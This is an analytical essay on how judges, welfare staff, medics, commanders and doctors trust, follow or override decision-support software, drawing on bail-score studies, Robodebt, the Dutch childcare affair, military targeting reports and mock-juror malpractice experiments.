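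Agreement with matched software is also weak confirmation. Suppose a medic misreads the facts in 10% of cases, and each misreading leads her to choose the wrong one of two casualties by her own standards. An independent adviser with the same error rate would make the same mistake as her in only 1% of cases. Software that copied her perfectly would do so in all 10%, and it would agree with her every time. Pozzi and colleagues' term "false confirmation" fits these shared mistakes, which become more common as the software matches her more closely.

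A close value match therefore isn't enough without accuracy. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* gives a formal account in which rational delegation depends on an agent's values, its accuracy and its reach, meaning the actions available to it. For example, one triage program might match a medic's values exactly but get the facts wrong in 20% of cases. Another might depart from her values in 5% of cases and get the facts wrong in 3%. If each of these faults leads to a choice she would reject and they occur independently, she would endorse 80% of the first program's choices and about 92% of the second's. She therefore has more reason to use the second, even though its values match hers less closely. Under the same analysis, trusting an agent with any problem whatever requires near-perfect value alignment and complete trust in what the agent believes, and these conditions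 are rare.

Holbrook and Wagner (2025) argue in *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* that people tend to trust AI too much to begin with, including in grave decisions, and that a well-aligned system will often need to gauge this tendency and counter it. In the Moment, by contrast, treats more delegation to matched software as success. A better test would also measure how often people rightly refuse to delegate. If medics handed 85% of decisions to matched software and 80% to software that misread every wound, their willingness to delegate would be a sign of danger.

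Ethical objections to the programme also concern responsibility and bias. DARPA's original plan included an ethical process for developing the technology and outreach to the wider policy community. Cohn and colleagues accept that software skewed towards one person's reasoning could produce outcomes that depart from medical standards, which raises questions of accountability. They also accept that it could amplify individual biases, for instance by giving patients with severe disabilities lower priority because a medic puts great weight on quality of life. They propose keeping personal matching within the limits of medical doctrine and ethics, and making each decision traceable.

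Such limits would rule out the worst matches, including some that the medic would like. They help less when doctrine permits either choice, as it may with the sergeant and the private, because the software then follows the medic's profile and its own weighting of the attributes. Traceable decisions would let a reviewer find that weighting, but Cohn and colleagues also hope that the software's justifications will reduce second-guessing afterwards. When there is no agreed right answer, a colleague who asks why the private didn't get the tourniquet may be the only person able to discover that the profile was wrong.

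## Records and inquiries from courts, welfare offices and military targeting

In the Moment is still an experiment, but courts and welfare offices have used decision-support systems for years. Kentucky has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976. Someone makes a value choice once, when setting up such a score, and the software applies it to every case. Staff see only the result, which looks like a finding about the person being assessed.

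### How a probability becomes "high risk"

McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reproduces the scoring sheet that Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013. It has 12 yes-or-no questions, each worth a set number of points. An invented defendant might score as follows:

| Answer on the sheet | Points |
|---|---|
| No verified local address for the past 12 months | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Another case pending | 7 |
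| Earlier failure to appear in court for a misdemeanour | 2 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 2 |
| Total | 14 |

Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, so this man was rated high risk. If a clerk had phoned his employer and verified his job, he would have scored 13, which is moderate. The judge saw only the label, and so couldn't tell that it depended on whether someone had verified the man's job.

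The points are meant to track how likely a defendant is to miss court or be rearrested. Data can be used to test whether they do, but not to decide where "high" should begin. Suppose a court considers one offence by a released defendant four times as bad as detaining one person. Releasing someone with a probability p of offending then has an expected harm of 4p, compared with 1 for detaining them, so the court should detain anyone whose risk is above 25%. If it considered an offence only twice as bad, the threshold would be 50%.

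An invented group of 1,000 defendants illustrates the effect of moving the cut-off. In this group, 500 have a 10% risk of offending if released, 300 have a 20% risk, 150 a 40% risk and 50 a 60% risk.

| Detain above | People detained | Would have offended | Would not have offended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 30% | 200 | 90 | 110 |
| 15% | 500 | 150 | 350 |

Lowering the cut-off from 50% to 30% stops 60 more offenders and locks up 90 more people who would not have offended. Lowering it again to 15% stops another 60 offenders and locks up another 240 people who would not have offended. The predictions are equally good in all three rows. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, call the choice of cut-off normative and point out that researchers often avoid it by using a measure of accuracy that covers all possible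 cut-offs. That is a sensible way to compare scores, but it lets a tool do well in a validation study without anyone having defended its cut-off.

Virginia based its cut-off for "low risk" offenders on its need for prison space. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, explain that the state lengthened sentences for violent offenders in 1994 and, to make room for them, set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. Its sentencing commission built a risk score and set the cut-off so that the lowest-scoring 25% fell below it. In July 2004 the commission raised the cut-off by three points, so some offenders who would have been above it in June now counted as "low risk" with the same history.

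A Virginia judge sees the result of a defendant's risk assessment as a ticked box on the cover sheet, labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The score itself is a few pages further in, and it ranks defendants without estimating how likely any of them is to reoffend. The box is ticked because the offender scored lower than most and the legislature wanted a quarter of such people out of prison. A judge might reasonably take the tick to mean that somebody had found him safe enough to release.

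People make value judgements before they set a cut-off for risk. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that deciding to make a prediction, choosing the outcome to predict and choosing a measure of accuracy all involve such judgements. For example, many tools predict rearrest, which depends partly on how heavily the police patrol a defendant's neighbourhood.

### A recommendation with no new information

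In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature recommended that judges set no money bail (a sum paid to leave jail before trial) for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but in the months before the law, judges had released only 32% of those defendants without money bail.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction because the state's way of calculating risk stayed the same. Lenient decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by about 50% compared with high-risk cases, which got no recommendation. Part of that rise may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had apparently been ignoring. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for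 this, she attributes a 30% to 40% increase in lenient decisions in cases near the cut-off to the recommendation alone.

She also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the label added no information. The rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

So a value judgement changed what judges did, although the facts were the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation takes some of the blame off the judge if a released defendant reoffends. The judges' trust was not necessarily misplaced. A legislature has some right to set bail policy, and a judge who follows its recommendation knowing where it came from is deferring to an elected body rather than a machine. But a judge who took "no money bail" for the software's conclusion about the defendant would be mistaken about whose judgement it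 was, and the record would look the same in both cases.

### Judges who disagreed with the score about youth

Stevenson and Doleac's study of Virginia is the clearest case of judges declining to follow a score because they had other aims. It compared nonviolent offenders who scored just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups were nearly identical, except that those below the cut-off had a ticked box recommending diversion from jail or prison. Offenders with the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

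Much of the disagreement was about age. Young people reoffend more, so youth adds to the risk score, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old. After Virginia introduced the score, young defendants became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the figure was 15 points.

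The score did not reduce incarceration overall or lead to a robust fall in reoffending, and judges appeared to use it less over time. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac describe the judges' departures as systematic and suggestive of "alternative objectives". That seems right for age, and it is mostly reassuring. The judges noticed that the tool weighted age differently from how they did, and kept their own view. They could do so because age is printed on the form and judges have a settled opinion about it. They might not notice how the tool weights a less familiar factor.

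(Plea bargains complicate this, since prosecutors negotiate many of the sentences that judges then approve. Some of the leniency towards the young may be the prosecutors'.)

### The randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes what the researchers believe was the first randomised trial of a risk score with real judges, run in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, rates the risk that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula combines these ratings with other information, including the local tolerance for misbehaviour, and recommends either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. The judge received a printout with the scores and the recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. Across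 the first 1,891 cases, the printout had little overall effect on the judges' decisions or on what the defendants did next.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reanalysed slightly updated data from the trial. Judges who saw the recommendation made the decision it called for in 75.5% of cases, while judges who never saw it made the same decision as the formula in 69.9%. Seeing it therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so the 75.5% figure alone could make judges seem more reliant on it than they were. Judges disagreed with the formula in about 30 of every 100 cases without the recommendation, and in five or six fewer when they saw it.

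The recommendations also did not make the judges' decisions measurably more accurate. When the two disagreed, the formula was usually harsher than the judge, and following it automatically would have meant demanding cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

Calling a system "more accurate" also involves a value choice, because a simple error rate treats a needless demand for bail and a missed crime as equally bad. Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations might be too severe unless one considers a new crime serious enough. Someone who does could accept the same data and think the formula about right. In *War and Technology*, French similarly argues that in triage the kind of error matters as well as the number. She considers it unethical to use a system that makes fewer mistakes than medics but always underestimates the survival chances of one race.

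Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from Virginia and Dane County that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance by judges, and that this should ease fears of automation bias. (They report 70% agreement among judges who saw the recommendation, which is closer to the trial's figure for judges who didn't.) Their conclusion is fair for average effects on bail and sentencing, but less convincing as a general reassurance. The Kentucky recommendation had a large effect, and they note that good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States. Even when the average effect is small, a few judges can follow the tool closely, and racial disparities in sentencing grew in the Virginia courts that responded most to the score.

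Some judges also appear to trust software too little. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, one habit that set the weaker judges apart was jailing people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address does little to predict misconduct. Under bail law, judges mainly have to assess the risk of flight and rearrest, so this is largely a factual error, and these judges probably trusted the software's predictions too little. A judge who does so could still accept the cut-off without question.

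How closely judges follow a tool can also change with their own circumstances. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, although the software is unlikely to have become more trustworthy before each election.

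### A field experiment without an answer key

The bail studies can measure accuracy because released defendants either turn up in court or don't. University admissions decisions can't be checked this way, since people disagree about what kind of class a university should build. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with real consequences using 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle, reported in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*

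Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on the university's past decisions. The researchers built two versions of the scoring model from slightly different years of data, and chance decided which version's score the officers saw. The versions were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. This method resembles giving people random moral advice, except that the university could reasonably have used either score, so no application went forward with a score the researchers knew to be inferior.

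Showing officers the higher of an applicant's two scores raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be luck (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. But when officers saw the lower score, they admitted only about 4% of the applicants whose scores differed. The margin of error extends to an increase of about 1.1 points, so the experiment can't rule out that showing the higher score improved an applicant's chances by a quarter.

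The officers may also have found this score easy to set aside because it was meant to help them decide what to read first and didn't recommend admitting or rejecting anyone. But judges in Dane County received an explicit recommendation and still mostly decided for themselves, so the pattern suggested by the Kentucky result, that people resist scores and follow recommendations, doesn't always hold.

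### Selective adherence

Operators can also show selective adherence, following advice when it suits them and ignoring it when it doesn't. This matters most when the advice suits a prejudice. Earlier work by Albright on the same Kentucky reform, described by Lee and colleagues, found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In Virginia's most responsive courts, high-risk white defendants were more likely to get leniency than Black defendants with the same score. An overall compliance rate would not show either difference.

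Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, they found no sign that people followed an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. In the second, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group that the person being assessed belonged to, and this did not depend on whether the advice came from software or an expert.

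The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and did not find selective adherence. People sometimes cite this work as proof that officials follow algorithms when the output fits their stereotypes, which is wrong. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the recent Dutch childcare benefits scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group of civil servants from before the scandal.

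Departing from the software can also reduce unfairness. Lee and colleagues cite research on Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible child neglect see a risk score for the family. Following the score alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in how often the county investigated. When staff also used their own judgement, the gap was 9%. In another study of child welfare hotlines, staff were less likely to follow the software when it displayed a wrongly calculated score, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The researchers could identify these errors by comparing the displayed score with the correct one. Whether a correctly calculated score should lead to an investigation is a different kind of question, and the staff's success in responding to calculation errors is little help in deciding it.

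### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated calculations to demand repayment from people on welfare between 2015 and 2019. The benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures. The scheme divided the annual figure evenly and treated the result as the person's actual income in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the software would calculate $13,000 of undeclared income for the 13 fortnights in which she correctly reported earning nothing.

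This had a right answer, and the calculation, which was also unlawful, got it wrong. The royal commission that reported on the scheme in July 2023 found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an average alone didn't prove a debt. The government conceded the point in court only in November 2019, after it had pursued more than 400,000 people.

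The scheme also involved value judgements about how much checking the state owes someone before it sends a bill, and who should have to prove what. Officials put the burden of proof on recipients, who often had to find payslips from years before. Reasonable people can disagree about how much inconvenience is acceptable to recover public money. The inquiry could condemn the scheme without settling that question, because the averaging was wrong whatever the answer.

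The people who designed and defended Robodebt misplaced their trust, if trust is the right word, and some of them had seen the legal advice. The scheme is often described as a case of people trusting a machine too much, but that description fits the operators poorly, because the scheme saved money largely by removing the staff who used to check each discrepancy.

The Dutch affair left more room for an operator's judgement. The tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance and used a risk model to select applications for an official to review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official received no explanation of why the model had flagged an application. The model took into account whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. An official who saw many foreign names among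 the flagged files could have taken this as evidence about foreigners, when it was partly a result of the model's use of nationality.

The worst damage came from a rule that parents who couldn't account for a small part of their costs had to pay back the entire allowance, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. How harshly to treat a minor mistake is more like a contested question than anything in Robodebt. The country's highest administrative court accepted the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, until October 2019. One of the authority's own legal advisers had written in March 2017 that parents in one group of cases should get compensation, and the national ombudsman had published a critical report that August. A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

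Both inquiries examined provable errors (a false income, an unlawful use of nationality), and probably neither would have taken place without them. A lawful benefits system with accurate data might investigate every family whose risk of fraud is 5% or more. Of every 100 families at exactly 5%, it would put 95 innocent ones through months of suspicion to catch five. Many people would think the threshold was too low, but no court could declare it an error, and staff could report little except that they would have set it somewhere else. Scandals are therefore a poor sample of over-trust, because they come from cases where somebody could eventually prove that the system was wrong.

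### Options that never reach the commander

Officials in courts and welfare offices at least know which person they are deciding about, but in military targeting, software may also determine what the decision is about. Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that a system that filters options shapes the decision before a commander has considered any of them. He distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the case Talbert describes, the software has removed all but one target, so the commander's task is to approve a target rather than choose one.

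An invented example shows how a value choice can disappear in the process. Software ranks two targets by military value, minus a penalty for each civilian death it expects:

| Target | Military value | Expected civilian deaths | Score with a penalty of 0.2 | Score with a penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition depot | 10 | 8 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| Radio mast | 7 | 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The developers chose 0.2, so the screen shows the depot. The commander would have chosen 0.5 and preferred the mast, but nobody asks her to compare them. She considers the depot carefully and decides, perhaps defensibly, that destroying it justifies eight deaths, yet she still ends up with a strike she wouldn't have picked. The switch rate doesn't capture this because she never disagreed with the advice.

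Talbert's article is a practitioner's argument and offers no data on how often this happens. His main historical example is the Patriot missile crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. He acknowledges that this was ordinary automation bias, because the crews could see the contradicting evidence. He also describes a training exercise in which software watching hotel cameras gave low priority to the feed that showed a lightly disguised man leaving by a side door. An analyst found him later by rewinding the footage. The software did filter what the analyst saw, but the question was factual and the footage showed the right answer.

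Commanders have always relied on staff to filter their options. A headquarters staff sifts hundreds of possibilities and brings the general two or three, and it may leave out the one the general would have wanted. But the general can at least ask a staff officer what else they considered and why they dropped it. Software could keep a list of what it removed, and some of Talbert's proposals come close to requiring one, so his complaint is better directed at particular designs than at machine filtering in general.

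People who rely on a machine's judgement can also overlook the option of doing nothing. French retells the story of Michael Campbell, a US Marine colonel in Somalia who had orders to destroy three enemy tanks. As his unit approached, the turrets swung towards them, and both his superiors and his own men urged him to fire. He hesitated without quite knowing why. Then the hatches opened and children who had been playing inside climbed out. French asks how much harder it would have been to wait if a targeting system had firmly identified the tanks as urgent targets.

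A commander might receive a recommendation so strange that she can't judge it. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson gives the example of the 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Experts thought one of AlphaGo's moves was a mistake, but later decided that the move had won the game. Simpson expects military software to make similar recommendations, and a commander would then have to choose between her own judgement and advice whose benefits she can't see.

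The comparison is weaker for value questions. The game's result showed that AlphaGo's move was good, because everyone agrees on what it means to win at Go. If software recommends accepting eight civilian deaths to destroy a depot, winning the battle won't show that the depot was worth eight lives. Simpson also mentions that the program maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow victory over an 89% chance of a crushing one. That hardly matters in Go. In a military version, someone would have to decide what counts as winning and how much to give up for one more percentage point in the chance of winning.

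### What is known about machine-nominated targets

The most detailed public account of operators reviewing machine-generated targets concerns Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. The officers described Lavender as software that marked people as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. They also said each strike had a fixed allowance of civilian deaths, which was at times 15 or 20 for junior militants.

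The Israeli military disputes this. It has denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one, and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also says that analysts must examine each target independently, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. Talbert cites the reporting as an example of options narrowing under time pressure, but calls it politically contested and doesn't rest his argument on it. Outside researchers don't have the records that could settle the conflict between the officers' testimony and the military's account.

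If the 20-second figure is accurate, it is evidence of over-trust regardless of which strikes were justified, because nobody can read a file and weigh eight civilian lives in that time. It is therefore useful to record how long people look, which documents they open and what they thought before they saw the recommendation. An approval rate alone is much less useful. If a log showed that officers approved 98% of nominated targets, the nominations might have been excellent, the officers might have stopped reading, or the software might have shown them only targets they were sure to accept. In Dane County, a comparison group showed that most of the judges' apparent compliance was agreement they would have reached anyway, but no army has published a similar comparison.

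Slower reviews would fix only part of the problem. If there was an allowance of 15 or 20 deaths, it worked like Kentucky's 14 points, in that somebody decided how much one consideration should count against another, and the people handling individual cases received that decision as a limit. An officer who spent an hour on each file would catch more mistaken identities but would still apply the same limit.

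## Whether people can question the machine without being blamed

An officer who thinks an allowance of 15 civilian deaths is too high can refuse to approve the strike, and a medic who thinks the tablet undervalues the private can give him the tourniquet anyway. Whether they do so may depend on what they expect to happen to them afterwards. An argument in four steps suggests that they would usually be safer agreeing:

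1. The recommendation carries an ethical label or the institution's approval, so refusing it looks like refusing the right thing.
2. Refusing it leaves a record and needs a reason, while accepting it needs no explanation.
3. On a contested question, no later fact can vindicate the person who refused.
4. So agreeing is the safer course, whatever the operator thinks of the recommendation.

If the argument is sound, a high rate of agreement could come from caution instead of trust. A medic might think the tablet's priorities are wrong and still follow them every time, and the log would look the same as if the medic trusted the tablet completely.

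### Ethical labels and official approval

The clearest example of an ethical label is still only a proposal. In *An Ethically Assisted Future*, a paper written at the US Naval War College, Robinson, a Navy commander, describes an "Ethical Assistant" that would compare military plans with the state's professed values. If a strategist wanted to destroy a power station, the software would estimate the direct deaths, the longer-term effects of losing the electricity and how local people might cope. It would then flag any effects that conflict with those values. Robinson says that such assistants shouldn't be able to direct actions and that people must not cede control over ethics to machines. He hopes the flags will start debates about competing values.

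The same proposal shows how a label might discourage debate. Robinson expects strategists to use the assistant's analysis when they persuade commanders that a plan is appropriate. A staff officer who objects then has to argue against both a colleague and software that everyone in the room knows as the guardian of national values. Those values don't settle how many deaths a power station is worth, and citizens of the same state would disagree about the answer. Robinson accepts that different schools of ethics would produce different recommendations, but a commander who sees only the finished analysis may not know which school produced it.

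Official approval is much more common than an ethical label. Kentucky's legislature backed the bail recommendation, and hospitals choose the software that their doctors use. An operator who rejects such a system's advice may have to explain why they know better than the institution that installed it.

People can also face moral criticism for refusing to use AI. Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that commanders are not free of blame if they choose a slower or less discriminating human process when a more precise AI option is available, because they accept harm they could have avoided. This is reasonable if the AI is more precise about who is in a building. But a superior could make the same complaint about a medic who rejects the AI's recommendation to treat the sergeant, even though nobody can measure whether the AI gives continuity of care the right weight.

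### What an override costs

Some hospitals permanently store an AI system's findings with the scan, according to *Radiologist burnout*. A radiologist who dismisses a finding therefore leaves evidence that a patient's lawyer can use years later. In a survey of breast-imaging specialists, over 52% of respondents named a lawsuit as a source of stress.

People may still disagree with a recommendation when they have to give a reason and the disagreement is recorded. In Kentucky, a judge could override the recommendation by giving the pretrial officer a brief reason by phone, such as "flight risk". Albright analysed about 131,000 cases and found that the recommendation raised the share given lenient bail by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. This implies that judges still set money bail in roughly half of the cases where the legislature had recommended against it.

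In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the highest scores on the child welfare screening tool lead to an investigation by default, and hotline staff who want to close the call instead need a supervisor's approval. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that Carnegie Mellon University researchers had found that staff disagreed with the tool's scores about a third of the time. That figure covers disagreement with any score, so it doesn't show how often staff asked a supervisor for an override or how many chose not to ask.

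Such a rule could raise or lower the screener's risk of being blamed. Asking for approval takes time and reveals the screener's doubts to the person who writes their performance review. But if the supervisor agrees and the child later comes to harm, two people made the decision. A cautious screener might prefer that to overriding the score alone.

An override log cannot show how many people disagreed and kept quiet. If operators overrode 5% of the machine's recommendations, they may have disagreed with 5% of them or with 40%.

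### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagrees

The best evidence on blame comes from experiments in which people judge a doctor as if they were jurors in a malpractice case. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that liability is likely to influence whether hospitals adopt AI tools and whether doctors follow their advice. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but the two sides bargain based on the verdict they think likely.

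Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave US adults a story about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital routinely used an AI system that recommended a dose of a chemotherapy drug, either the standard 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Higher ratings meant less liability.

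Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with US adults, German adults and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, while American courts leave the decision to lay jurors. The table arranges the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave:

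| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

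Both research teams mainly compare doctors who accept a recommendation with doctors who reject it, but these two groups also give different doses. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose shows the effect of agreement more clearly. In 2020, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points at either dose, while giving the standard dose instead of the high one raised it by 0.68. So participants gave more weight to agreement with the AI than to standard care.

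The value US adults placed on a doctor agreeing with AI advice fell from 1.22 points in 2020 to 0.42 in 2023, although Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the legal incentive to accept such advice would grow as AI became more common. The two surveys worded the question differently and excluded different shares of participants (about a third in 2020 and nearly half in 2023), so the fall may not reflect a change in attitudes. But it does suggest the first experiment overstated how much protection a doctor can count on from following AI advice.

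The German results are less uniform. Physicians were clearly harsher on a colleague who gave the high dose against the AI's advice, but the difference for the standard dose was small enough to be due to chance. Among German adults, the difference was detectable only for the standard dose.

Radiology offers a closer look at verdicts. It has more AI applications cleared by the US regulator than any other specialty, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist overlooked bleeding in a stroke patient's brain:

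| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed the bleed too, and participants saw an error rate | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist fared nearly 20 points worse with participants after disagreeing with the AI than when no AI was used. Agreeing with the AI helped by only about six points, unless participants also learned how often its "no bleed" results were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and that they sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes errors.

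These experiments support the claim that disagreeing with a machine is risky, but neither the chemotherapy experiments nor the radiology one included a human adviser for comparison. A jury would probably also be harsh on a radiologist who ignored a colleague's warning about a bleed, so the penalty may have little to do with machines.

The other reservation is that the doctors who rejected the AI's advice all turned out to be wrong. Malpractice experiments have to include an injury because patients don't sue over good results. A doctor who rejects a bad recommendation and cures the patient never faces a jury, and might earn a good deal of credit from colleagues. Real doctors presumably consider that possibility too when they decide whether to disagree with the AI.

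### Albright's bail judges and the mistakes nobody sees

Albright built a simple model of how blame could make a judge follow a recommendation that contains no new information. The judge compares the expected cost to their own reputation of two choices. Money bail costs the judge something if the defendant stays in jail. Release costs the judge much more if the defendant then commits a crime. In symbols, the judge sets money bail when

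p × M > d × J

Here p is the chance that a released defendant offends or misses court, M is the blame for releasing someone who does, d is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and J is the downside for the judge of jailing someone.

Suppose J is 1, M is 10 and d is 50%. The judge then sets money bail for anyone whose risk is above 5%. Now suppose the legislature recommends release, and the judge can cite that recommendation if something goes wrong. If this halves M to 5, the threshold rises to 10%. A defendant with an 8% risk now goes home without paying, although the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

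The Kentucky data fit this model in one respect. Judges already had the risk levels, yet the share of lenient decisions rose by 10 to 20 percentage points at every score that received the recommendation. Among defendants with a score of 13, just below the high-risk cut-off, it rose by 10.1 percentage points from 18%.

But this doesn't establish that blame was the cause. Judges may have felt a duty to follow elected lawmakers, or they may have taken the cut-off as guidance about how much risk society will accept. Albright didn't measure how much blame judges received or expected, but infers it from their decisions and a few anecdotes. In one, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal after his office set low bail for a man who went on to kill, and part of the complaint was that the bail didn't fit the risk assessment. The blame explanation also fits the finding that elected judges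 follow recommendations to detain more closely just before a vote, since voters are the people likely to blame them.

The model also explains why so many judges felt able to ignore the recommendation. McKay points out that a mistake in bail becomes visible only if the judge is lenient, so a Kentucky judge who overrode the recommendation was choosing the stricter option, whose mistakes stay hidden.

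Agreeing with the software may not always be safer for a judge. When a judge follows a harsh recommendation, the judge can point to the software's recommendation, and no mistake can come to light. When the recommendation is lenient, the judge must choose between following it, which gives them the software's support, and making a harsher decision, whose mistakes would stay hidden. Kentucky's judges split about evenly between the two. A similar conflict could arise in targeting. An officer who refuses a strike may be blamed if the target later kills someone, but no report will count the civilians the strike would have killed.

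### When no later fact can vindicate the dissenter

On a pure value question, nothing can prove a person right or wrong for refusing the machine's recommendation, so the lack of a right answer doesn't by itself make it safer to agree.

Suppose a tablet recommends treating a sergeant before a private. One medic follows the recommendation, and the private dies. In an identical case, another medic overrides it and treats the private first, and the sergeant dies. Each medic has saved one person and lost one, and neither can prove that their priorities were right. The investigator asks the second medic why she ignored the recommendation, but is less likely to ask the first why she followed it, because the investigator treats following it as the normal choice, which needs no defence. If the tablet had shown the survival chances without recommending anyone, both medics would have had to explain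 their choices.

When there is no agreed right answer, people who disagree with the machine lose some of their best defences. In the radiology experiment, participants became more lenient when they learned the AI's error rate. A developer can calculate an error rate for detecting brain bleeds, but not for judging how much continuity of care should count. A lawyer defending the second medic could cite how often the tablet misreads a pulse, but that would be irrelevant if the tablet had read this pulse correctly.

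Many objections in real life also involve a fact that somebody can check. A medic who overrides the tablet because its sensor has slipped can show that it slipped, and Robodebt's internal critics could point to the law. People who object to a system's priorities might therefore look for a factual fault to raise instead. This could be useful if it uncovers real faults, but fixing them would leave the priorities unexamined.

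### Blame for obeying, and protection for careful dissent

In studies by Myers and Everett, participants said they would blame a person more for following an AI's moral advice than for following a human's. This suggests that software's advice is a weaker excuse than a colleague's. The evidence is especially relevant here because it concerns moral dilemmas rather than missed tumours. However, the studies compared two kinds of adviser, so they don't show that following an AI draws more blame than refusing its advice.

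In the interviews reported in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, some doctors worried about their legal position if they departed from an AI recommendation. A psychiatrist also said that if a colleague trusted a machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. If doctors expect blame either way, fear of blame gives them less reason to agree with the machine than if they expected it only for disagreeing.

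Existing studies don't clearly show what makes an operator seem responsible. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* gave participants one of three versions of a fictional legal decision with a bad outcome. The versions differed in what the AI did, how much authority the human had and how easily the human could intervene. All three features changed together, so the experiment can't show which affected the blame.

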